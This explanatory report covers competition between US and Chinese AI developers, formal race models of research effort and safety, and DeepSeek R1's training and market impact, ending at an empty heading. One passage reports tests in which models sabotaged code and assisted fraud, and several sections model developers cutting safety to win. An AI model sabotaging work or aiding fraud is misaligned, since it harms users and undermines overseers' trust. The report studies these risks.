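# Competition between Chinese and US AI developers and its effect on the pace of AI development

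## The companies, the technology and the ways a rival can change the pace

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models come from a small number of companies in the United States and China. American developers have led throughout, but since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese developers have stayed close enough behind that companies, investors and governments on each side now plan with the other in mind. This competition may make AI advance faster, as is commonly assumed, but a close rival can also slow progress by taking away revenue, splitting scarce chips among more companies and bringing on trade restrictions. People who cite the competition often have something to gain from a particular view of its effect.

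### How a model is made and run

A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is software that takes in and produces text, images or computer code. It consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train a model, engineers feed it an enormous body of text, have it predict each next word fragment, and adjust the parameters slightly after each error. Later, they reward it for useful answers and for solving problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as programming tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

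Running a finished model is a separate expense from training it. The model performs a calculation for every token, or fragment of text, that it takes in or produces, so developers usually charge by the token. Training and running a model both need computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between training its next model and serving customers of its current one.

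Engineers can save computation by designing a model so that only part of it works on each token. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese developers rely heavily on these "mixture-of-experts" designs. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 "experts", of which only 16 are active at a time, according to Financial Express' *Kimi K3 boom puts Moonshot AI on track for $50 billion IPO*.

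Developers also choose how to distribute a model. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A closed model stays with its developer or licensed partners, and customers pay to send it requests. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed, though Chan noted exceptions such as Google's Gemma. An open release spreads the model widely, but the developer loses some income because other firms can run the model themselves, and it cannot withdraw the model later.

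### The developers and their money

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, depends on outside investors. It had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. It raised $122 billion in March 2026. That autumn it hoped to raise at least $30 billion more, then cut the target to $15–20 billion amid doubts about spending on AI infrastructure, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

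Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 in the largest stock-market debut on record, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. It raised another $26 billion in a private sale of shares. El Cronista's *Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) lists Google, Nvidia and Microsoft among the buyers, so Google owns part of a company that competes with its own Gemini models.

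Even Google's income from advertising and cloud computing no longer covers its spending. Its parent, Alphabet, expects capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026. In the third quarter it spent $51.4 billion, against $42.3 billion of cash from its operations, and it raised money by issuing bonds and new shares, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown* (2026).

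DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, first funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to Techzine's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek is set to raise 6 billion euros* (2026). In mid-2026 it took outside money for the first time, in a round of more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), of which Liang put in about 20 billion. The technology group Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the largest outside backers. Of the outside investors, only China's state-backed AI fund got voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026).

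Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Its backers include Alibaba and Tencent, and it reached a valuation of about $50 billion in the autumn, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026). Zhipu, known internationally as Z.ai, makes the GLM models. It raised about HK$4.17 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and sold another $4 billion of shares in July, according to Exame's *Na guerra da IA chinesa, Z.AI paga o preço da corrida* (2026).

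The two largest Chinese spenders are established internet companies. Alibaba, an online retailer with a big cloud business, develops the Qwen models. Its capital spending rose 60% to 50.5 billion yuan (roughly $7.5 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, and it spent more cash than it took in, according to 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026). ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, made $20 billion in profit in the first half of the year, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. It was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion for 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to $725 billion, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia’s second-largest in 2026* (2026).

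### Pace, catching up and adoption

People often mean different things by an "AI race". They may mean the pace of AI development, which is the rate at which the best models improve. They may also mean one side catching up by shortening the other's lead, which is the number of months between one side reaching a level of capability and the other reaching it. A follower can shorten the lead by reusing published methods or by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Others mean adoption, the rate at which people and organisations start using models.

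Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that the best models' capability, rivals' progress in catching up, and adoption can change at different rates. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 but above both companies' previous generation, Financial Express reported. Moonshot had moved closer to the leaders without improving on the best model in the world. Then, 48 hours after the launch, it stopped taking new subscribers because demand was close to exceeding its computing capacity. Total use was still well up, and daily revenue had risen at least sixfold since the launch. Capability can also grow without giving most customers anything new to adopt. In October 2026 Alphabet announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, and offered it at first only to selected defenders.

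According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), American strategy concentrates on the frontier and Chinese strategy on putting good, cheap models to use across the economy. An American success at the frontier therefore need not worry a Chinese official who cares mainly about widespread use.

### How a rival could speed development up

A strong competitor could raise the pace, or adoption, through investment, release timing, published methods, price, government policy and relaxed caution.

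Investment is the most visible way a rival can change the pace of development. In the autumn of 2026 DeepSeek set out to raise about 50 billion yuan, and after its V4 Flash model did well, investors offered at least 80 billion, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least US$12 billion in Tencent-backed funding*. Such funding buys compute, and DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei processors in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek's success predictably enlarges its own budget. Whether it also enlarges OpenAI's or Google's is a more interesting question, and answering it takes evidence about decisions inside those companies.

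Release timing matters because models go out of date quickly. Models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, El Cronista reports, citing an analysis by Inviu. A developer that holds back a finished model for three months may therefore lose a good part of the time it has to earn money from it. A rival's launch can also lead a developer to reassign staff. *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (Asianet Newsable, 2025) reports that after Google's Gemini 3 appeared in late 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and paused work on advertising and shopping tools to improve ChatGPT. Earlier launches give the public access to models sooner, but they don't necessarily mean that the technology was invented sooner.

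Published methods help competitors whether or not those competitors feel threatened. Chan told the committee that DeepSeek designed and published a less compute-intensive form of "attention", the step in which a model relates each token to the others, and that other Chinese developers, including Z.ai, then adopted it. Their gain came from DeepSeek's openness as much as from rivalry.

Price mainly affects adoption. DeepSeek made a 75% discount on its V4 Pro model permanent, and The Decoder calculated that this left it roughly 11 times cheaper than GPT-5.5 for input text and 35 times cheaper for output text. Low prices bring in customers who would otherwise have waited, and they put pressure on rivals to cut their own costs. But adoption doesn't depend on price alone. Z.ai raised its prices to developers by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and Exame reported that use of its service grew 400%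 in the same period.

Governments can respond to a foreign rival by removing obstacles to domestic AI development. The United States has sought faster permits for data centres and fewer regulations on developers. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China.

Of the ways a rival can speed up development, reduced caution is the hardest to document. A developer that fears losing its place might test a new model for less time or release it with known problems. Anthropic's own research has found models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in controlled tests, and such findings have fed worries about control as companies race to deploy, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). These findings are evidence of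 a danger, but showing that rivalry made it worse would require knowing how long the developer would have tested the model without a rival.

### How a rival could slow it down

Competition can also slow progress by duplicating work. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance each train their own models, and because China is short of advanced chips, these five similar projects use compute that could have gone into one larger one. But five teams try more ideas than one, and open publication reduces the duplication.

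A rival can also change the pace by making companies more secretive. Chan said American companies now share less of their most advanced research, but linked the change to the growing scale and cost of compute rather than to China. A competitor that learns quickly from published work would give them another reason to withhold it, which would leave researchers everywhere with less to build on.

A price war can reduce the revenue that pays for research. Zhipu lost 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) in the first half of 2026 on revenue of 954 million, while Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot cut their prices. Yet its spending on research and development rose 36.6%, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). Zhipu can sell $4 billion of new shares in a day, so it does not need to fund its research from sales. Lost revenue would limit that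 research only once investors became unwilling to cover the gap.

Trade restrictions slow a rival more directly. In November 2026 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that changing government policies on compute might lead the company to lower its long-term capacity targets and its overall investment plan. 饶 reported that Wu expected cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% in the following year, after growth of 53% in the latest quarter. Chan argued that US controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but have also spurred China to build its own chip industry, which could leave it less exposed later.

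### When a rival is credible

These effects are likely to be large only if the competitor has comparable capability, customers who could switch to it, and the means to keep competing.

To meet the capability test, a model only has to be good enough that a buyer would consider it. Whether customers would switch depends partly on who they are. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-service agent, and an American developer could plausibly have had that business. By contrast, about 74% of Zhipu's revenue comes from systems on customers' own premises, mainly at Chinese state companies and financial institutions, according to Exame. American companies had little prospect of winning those contracts, so Zhipu's growth there takes little from them.

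An AI developer needs chips, staff and money to keep competing, and one good model does not guarantee them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regained their lead after DeepSeek released R1, and Techzine judged DeepSeek's V4 less competitive against its rivals than R1 had been. DeepSeek's later fundraising makes it a more durable competitor than it was in January 2025, even though its model caused far more alarm then.

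### Telling cause from coincidence

AI development was already speeding up before any of these companies alarmed a rival, with spending, capability and use all rising. Almost any event is therefore followed by an acceleration, which alone does not show that the event caused it.

Alphabet raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending in July, the month Moonshot launched Kimi K3, but the timing does not show that the launch caused the increase. The new forecast was between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). The previous one was already around $190 billion, so Kimi K3 could account for at most $5 billion to $15 billion. Alphabet's cloud revenue also doubled over the year to the third quarter, which is reason enough to build data centres. Similarly, Moonshot's preparations for a stock-market listing became widely known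 just after the launch of Kimi K3, but they had begun before it, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026).

The effect of a rival's launch is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a company's spending grew by 60% a year before the launch and by 65% a year after it, the launch accounts for at most five percentage points of that growth, unless growth would otherwise have slowed. Higher spending also does not necessarily mean faster progress. Alibaba attributed part of its spending increase to higher prices for chip components, and that part bought no extra compute.

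JPMorganChase argues that DeepSeek's R1, the best-known case, revealed a competition that was already under way but did not change it. This is probably right about the engineering, since the Chinese work behind R1 predated the alarm. It is less convincing about behaviour, because learning that a rival is closer than they thought can change investors' and officials' decisions even if the rival's position has not changed.

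People's statements about their motives are limited evidence. An executive who wants lighter regulation or looser export rules has a reason to mention China, and AI companies have argued in Washington that trade restrictions cost them the revenue they need to stay at the frontier. Decisions are better evidence when they can be dated and require a company to give something up. OpenAI's "code red" is an example, although the rival in that case was American. Altman's memo came within weeks of Google's release and named the projects OpenAI would put aside.

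## What models of races predict when a follower catches up

Mathematical models of races predict what changes when a follower catches up, which helps distinguish the effects of rivalry from coincidence. The two most relevant models deal with how much competitors spend on research and how much risk they accept. Neither model is about China and the United States, and both rest on assumptions that only partly fit the AI industry.

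### Research effort and the inverted U

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition encourages innovation. A firm with strong rivals earns less from a new product, so it has less reason to invent one, but a firm with no serious rival has little reason to improve. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) argued that both effects are real, and that which is stronger depends on how far apart the firms are in technology.

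In their model, each industry has two firms, and technology improves in steps. The firms are either level ("neck-and-neck") or one step apart. Each firm chooses a research intensity E, which is its chance per unit of time of moving up a step. Research costs E²/2, so doubling the chance quadruples the cost. A laggard also has a chance h of catching up for free by copying. A leader earns a profit of π and a laggard earns nothing. Level firms earn π/2 each if they collude fully and nothing if they fight on price. Competition, c, is one minus the fraction of π that a level firm earns, so it ranges from 0.5 to 1.

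A level firm that gets ahead gains cπ. Stiffer competition increases this gain because it lowers what the firm earns by staying level. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect. A laggard's research, by contrast, only brings it level, and if competition has removed the profit from being level, it has less to work for. They call this the Schumpeterian effect, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. In equilibrium the research intensities are:

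Level firm: E₀ = √(h² + 2cπ) − h

Laggard: E₁ = √(h² + E₀² + 2π) − h − E₀

With illustrative values of π = 0.5 and h = 0.3, the formulas give these results:

| Competition (c) | Research by each level firm | Research by a laggard | Share of time the firms are level | Steps per unit of time, including catching up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 42% | 0.785 |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.804 |
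| 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 27% | 0.790 |

The last column rises and then falls, which is the inverted U. As competition increases, firms that are level put more effort into research, and one soon takes the lead. The laggard then has little reason to catch up, so the industry spends more of its time with one firm ahead and little research.

To test the idea, Aghion and colleagues studied 311 firms listed in London, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. The sample included every firm whose name began with a letter from A to L and every firm that spent heavily on research, except those with missing data or big mergers. They counted patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and measured competition on a scale that rises as profit margins shrink and reaches 1 when there is no margin. Patenting rose with competition up to about 0.95, close to the median of the data, and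 then fell.

Innovation can itself change how competitive an industry is, so they also used changes in competition that came from outside the industry, through the Thatcher-era privatisations, the European single market and interventions by the British competition authority. The curve kept its shape in this test. It also appeared when they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, but few firms had reported their spending and the result was not statistically significant.

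The measure of competition is based on profit margins, whereas a Chinese developer that catches up changes the gap between the firms. The model's prediction about that gap is simpler. At the highest level of competition in the table, a laggard that catches up triples its research, from 0.24 to 0.74, and the leader's research rises from zero to 0.74. The British data are consistent with this, since industries whose firms were close in productivity had more patents at every level of competition.

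The leader does no research in this model because Aghion and colleagues assumed that whenever a leader innovates again, the laggard automatically learns the leader's previous technology. The gap can therefore never exceed one step, and a leader gains nothing from more research. This describes OpenAI and Google poorly, since both have kept investing heavily while ahead. The direction of the predicted effect is more believable than its size.

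### Caution and the size of the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which haste can harm everyone, whereas the firms in the previous model risk only their own money. Several teams race to build the first true AI. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

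Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by L. To win, the follower must choose a safety level at least L below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, the follower gets at most s − L from undercutting and s(1 − e) from letting the leader win. These are equal at s = L/e, where the follower stops undercutting, so the leader chooses a safety level of L/e, or 1 if L/e is greater than 1.

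When e = 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead. If the leader has a capability of 1.5 and the follower 0.7, the lead is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If the follower has 1.4, the lead is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. If the leader chose to be more careful in this closer race, the follower could overtake it. For example, at a safety level of 0.5, the leader would score 1.0. The follower could then choose 0.39, score 1.01 and win, with a 39% chance of a success worth 1. It would prefer this to letting the leader win, which would be worth nothing to it. So the leader cuts its safety level, and the two keep undercutting each other until the leader reaches 0.1. At that point, the follower could match the leader's score only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain.

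Less hostile teams take less risk. When hostility (e) is 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2, and any lead of 0.5 or more gives complete safety. This result formalizes a claim now common in American politics, that a large lead over China leaves room for caution.

Surprisingly, disaster can become more likely when teams know more about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give a chance of disaster of zero, 33% and 42% respectively. A team that knows no capabilities has little reason to cut safety, because capabilities vary so widely that a small gain in speed will probably not decide the race. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When all capabilities are public,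 a leader with a close rival knows that it has to cut safety sharply. A leader far ahead can be safer, but only up to complete safety, so the lower risk in those races does not fully offset the higher risk in close ones.

Private knowledge can be more dangerous than public knowledge. With e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% with no knowledge, 78% with private knowledge and 67% with public knowledge.

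The result also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces that rule with a lottery in which better performance only improves the odds, by an amount that depends on the "decisiveness" of the race. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1 and a 98% chance at 20. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but cut back on safety if they are close. The paper finds that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except when decisiveness is high. News that a Chinese model is close behind should therefore do the most harm if people believe that a lead of a few months will decide the race.

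### A single winner and a fixed finish line

According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) assumes that whoever controls it first gains a "decisive strategic advantage" and can dominate everyone else. AGI here means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. The assumption is open to doubt. If it is false, the losers can catch up later, and losing is much less frightening.

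Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the race has no finish line. AI products have few of the network effects that tie customers to whoever came first, and the top developers change places almost monthly. The strongest reply is that an AI able to improve itself could turn a short lead into a lasting one. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. They may be right about those limits, but the possibility has become harder to dismiss. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point to the large part that coding agents already play in AI engineering as an early sign of self-improvement.

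A close rival affects a firm's caution differently when the race has no finish line. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research moves forward at its own slower speed, g. Whenever the best model is ahead of safety research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

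In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the outcome depends on the level of risk, expressed as a single rate, λ. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain restraint, so they race. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing no longer makes sense for them, and they can sustain pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety research. Between these thresholds, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

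With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with λ = 0.9. A leader that races from the start earns 0.345 per unit of its initial profit. If it instead slows down while its rival keeps racing, and races again once the rival has caught up, it earns 0.340. The difference is small, but it is enough to keep a leader racing if it expects no restraint in return. If it does expect restraint, it may wait for the follower to catch up, after which both slow down. In this model, developers can therefore become more cautious when the lead disappears, which is the reverse of what happens in *Racing to the Precipice*.

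Information also has a different effect in the newer model. If firms can hide their internal AI systems until release, each can build a lead before the other notices, which makes restraint harder to sustain. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they cannot use what they learn to reward a rival's restraint or respond to a breach of it. Competing AI developers face each other again with every new AI system, so the newer model is closer to their situation in this respect.

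The risk also depends on what the follower does. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can either use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. In the model, a follower that is very hostile and not far behind will gamble on an unsafe version, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. A follower that is moderately hostile or weak will wait, so catching up raises the risk. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. This is a little behavioural evidence that followers gamble, but the participants were playing a game with no real company or country at stake.

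### Copying

*Racing to the Precipice* leaves out copying, although AI developers copy each other often. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson conclude from such cases that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. They accept that some technologies don't spread so easily. For decades, most competitors have been unable to build the machines that make the most advanced chips, because doing so takes enormous capital and manufacturing know-how that can't be downloaded.

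Aghion and colleagues include copying as the chance h. With π = 0.5 and the fiercest competition, raising h from 0 to 0.3 cuts each level firm's research from 1.00 to 0.74, because a lead that others can copy is worth less. Yet the industry's best technology advances faster, at 0.40 steps per unit of time instead of 0.34. Laggards catch up sooner, so the firms are level 27% of the time instead of 17%, and in this model only level firms advance the best technology.

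*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a different answer by assuming that leaders keep working. In the model, three developers divide their compute among research, safety and customers. AI progresses from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months when the developers race, but would take 69 months under a common rule that limited everyone's research to the level best for them jointly.

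If every developer published its findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace as under the rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. Real publication is slower and less complete. The 18 months is an input that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the rivalry so that the developers would choose that speed. The model calculated the 69 months, but that figure depends on the same scenario.

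Followers may also hold back to learn from others' mistakes. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), the advantage of being first can lead firms to release AI too early, but some firms delay entering the market so that rivals do the experimenting for them. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), if the leader stops, a follower that relies little on the leader's ideas catches up faster than one that depends on them. A measured lead of six months could thus be worth more against an imitator than against an independent inventor.

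### Two countries or many companies

Many models of the contest have two players, each acting as a single decision-maker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this fairly represents the United States and China, though it accepts that private companies and smaller states may be players too. The two governments may also have different goals. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

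More players usually make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, with e = 1, μ = 2 and no information about capabilities, the risk of disaster is zero with two teams and 60% with five. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when a fixed stock of resources is split among more firms, the firms devote less of it to safety and more to speed. When there are enough firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

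In *Racing to the Precipice*, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends only on its distance from the team in second place. If an American company is second, a Chinese developer that moves from a distant fourth to a close third does not change the leader's safety level in this model.

That conclusion assumes that every team is equally hostile to every other, which is doubtful here. Suppose instead that an American leader is 0.1 ahead of an American rival, with an enmity of 0.3, and 0.2 ahead of a Chinese rival, with an enmity of 1. Applied to each rival separately, the formula gives the leader a safety level of 0.33 against the American rival and 0.2 against the Chinese one. The Chinese company reduces the leader's caution more, even though it is further behind. Whether this happens in practice depends on if the people who decide when to release a model share their government's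 fear of China or mainly worry about losing customers to American rivals.

### Three predictions

**A closer follower raises both sides' effort.** If this prediction is right, American developers should have added money, compute or staff to frontier research beyond their existing plans when a Chinese model came close to matching theirs, and Chinese developers should have done the same. Price cuts alone would not count, since they mainly affect adoption. A leader that kept to its plans would be evidence against the prediction, as would Chinese laggards that gave up frontier research when competition at home removed their profits.

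**Cheap copying weakens the leader's incentive to invest.** The clearest sign of this would be a leader cutting its research budget after others had reproduced its results. A leader that kept spending but published less, or restricted access to its models, would still have an incentive to invest and would be protecting it. Fast progress across the industry would not refute the prediction, because copying can speed up an industry while discouraging each firm in it from investing.

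**A smaller lead reduces caution.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the commercial pressure behind this prediction. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor. Shorter tests, abandoned safety commitments and releases with known faults would all support the prediction if they followed a narrowing of the lead and the decision-makers were responding to China rather than to an American rival. This is the least secure of the three predictions, because work by Fudenberg and Koh, and by Stafford and colleagues, describes conditions in which a race becomes safer when the follower catches up. Agreed limits between close rivals, or a follower that became more careful as it caught up, would support that work.

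## DeepSeek R1 and the American response in 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and American investors, executives and politicians reacted within a week. The episode is an early test of the prediction that leading companies work harder when a competitor is closer behind them. American companies changed some of their products afterwards, but it is much harder to tell whether they also built better models sooner.

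### How R1 learned to reason

R1 is a reasoning model, a kind of model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model in September 2024 with o1-preview. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general-purpose model it had released in December 2024, and published R1's trained parameters and a description of how it trained the model.

Developers had usually taught models to reason partly by having them imitate worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained using only reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each training step, the model attempted 32 questions, mostly in mathematics, programming and science, 16 times each. A program checked mathematical answers against known results and ran the model's code on test cases. The model earned rewards for correct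 answers and for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format.

The training algorithm scores each attempt against the others at the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. An older method needed a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate how well each attempt was going. Comparing attempts with each other avoids the computation that the second model required.

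After 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although this stage of training included no examples of how to do so. However, Guo and colleagues accept that V3, the model R1-Zero was built on, had already processed a great deal of mathematical reasoning from the web, including some answers written by OpenAI's models.

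R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a thought. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, a reward for keeping to one language, and about 800,000 further examples of reasoning, writing and other tasks. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The finished model came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests:

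| Test | Subject | DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces | Competition programming (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

Guo and colleagues took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because the model is hard to use from mainland China. An early commentary, *On DeepSeek's r1*, judged R1's answers slightly worse than o1's and further behind those of o3-mini and o3, which OpenAI had not yet released. R1 had matched a product that OpenAI was already selling, but not its more advanced models.

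### What the $6 million paid for

The training cost that newspapers quoted most, just under $6 million, belongs to V3. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek multiplied the hours its chips had worked by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It published the equivalent figures for R1 only in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* printed a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Together they give this account:

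| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

The V3 report states that its total leaves out earlier research and experiments. The R1 figures also omit trials on a smaller model. Neither total includes salaries or the cost of buying the chips, which were mostly Nvidia H800s.

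The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from V3's size and training data that it should have needed about 2.5 million hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. V3 also took far fewer hours than Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta used 30.84 million hours on better chips to train Llama. Much of that elevenfold difference probably comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses 37 billion parameters on each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion.

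Comparing the cost of one DeepSeek training run with an American company's whole budget was a mistake. In a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. He also cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion. If those reports were right, DeepSeek's spending as a company was not vastly different from that of its American rivals, although it had trained this model for much less.

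### Downloads, share prices and politics

DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American app store over the weekend before 27 January. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that it had more than 23 million downloads worldwide in its first 19 days, more than twice as many as ChatGPT's app had in its first 19 days (Lee, 2025, in *MMM*). About 2 million of the downloads were in the United States. DeepSeek's average number of daily users rose more than 700% in a week, while ChatGPT's fell by only 1%. Many people were evidently trying DeepSeek without giving up ChatGPT, so OpenAI had not yet lost much business to it.

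On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell almost 17%, erasing $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in history. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, and Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each dropped more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Investors feared that AI companies would buy fewer chips if good models needed fewer of them. Nvidia praised DeepSeek's work as an "excellent AI advancement" (*Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns*, 2025).

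The timing is odd if the cost of training alarmed investors, because DeepSeek had published V3's training cost a month earlier. R1 had been out for a week. Only the app's popularity and the resulting attention were new that weekend.

President Trump called R1 a positive development and "a wakeup call for our industries", according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that "they", apparently the Chinese, were trying to get a leg up on the United States in AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman called R1 impressive for its price and promised much better models. A few days later, in a Reddit Q&A, he conceded that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead" than in previous years, as Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI* reports. Because OpenAI depends on outside investors, Altman had little reason to exaggerate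 how much its lead was shrinking, though such a warning can be useful with policymakers in Washington.

### What American developers changed

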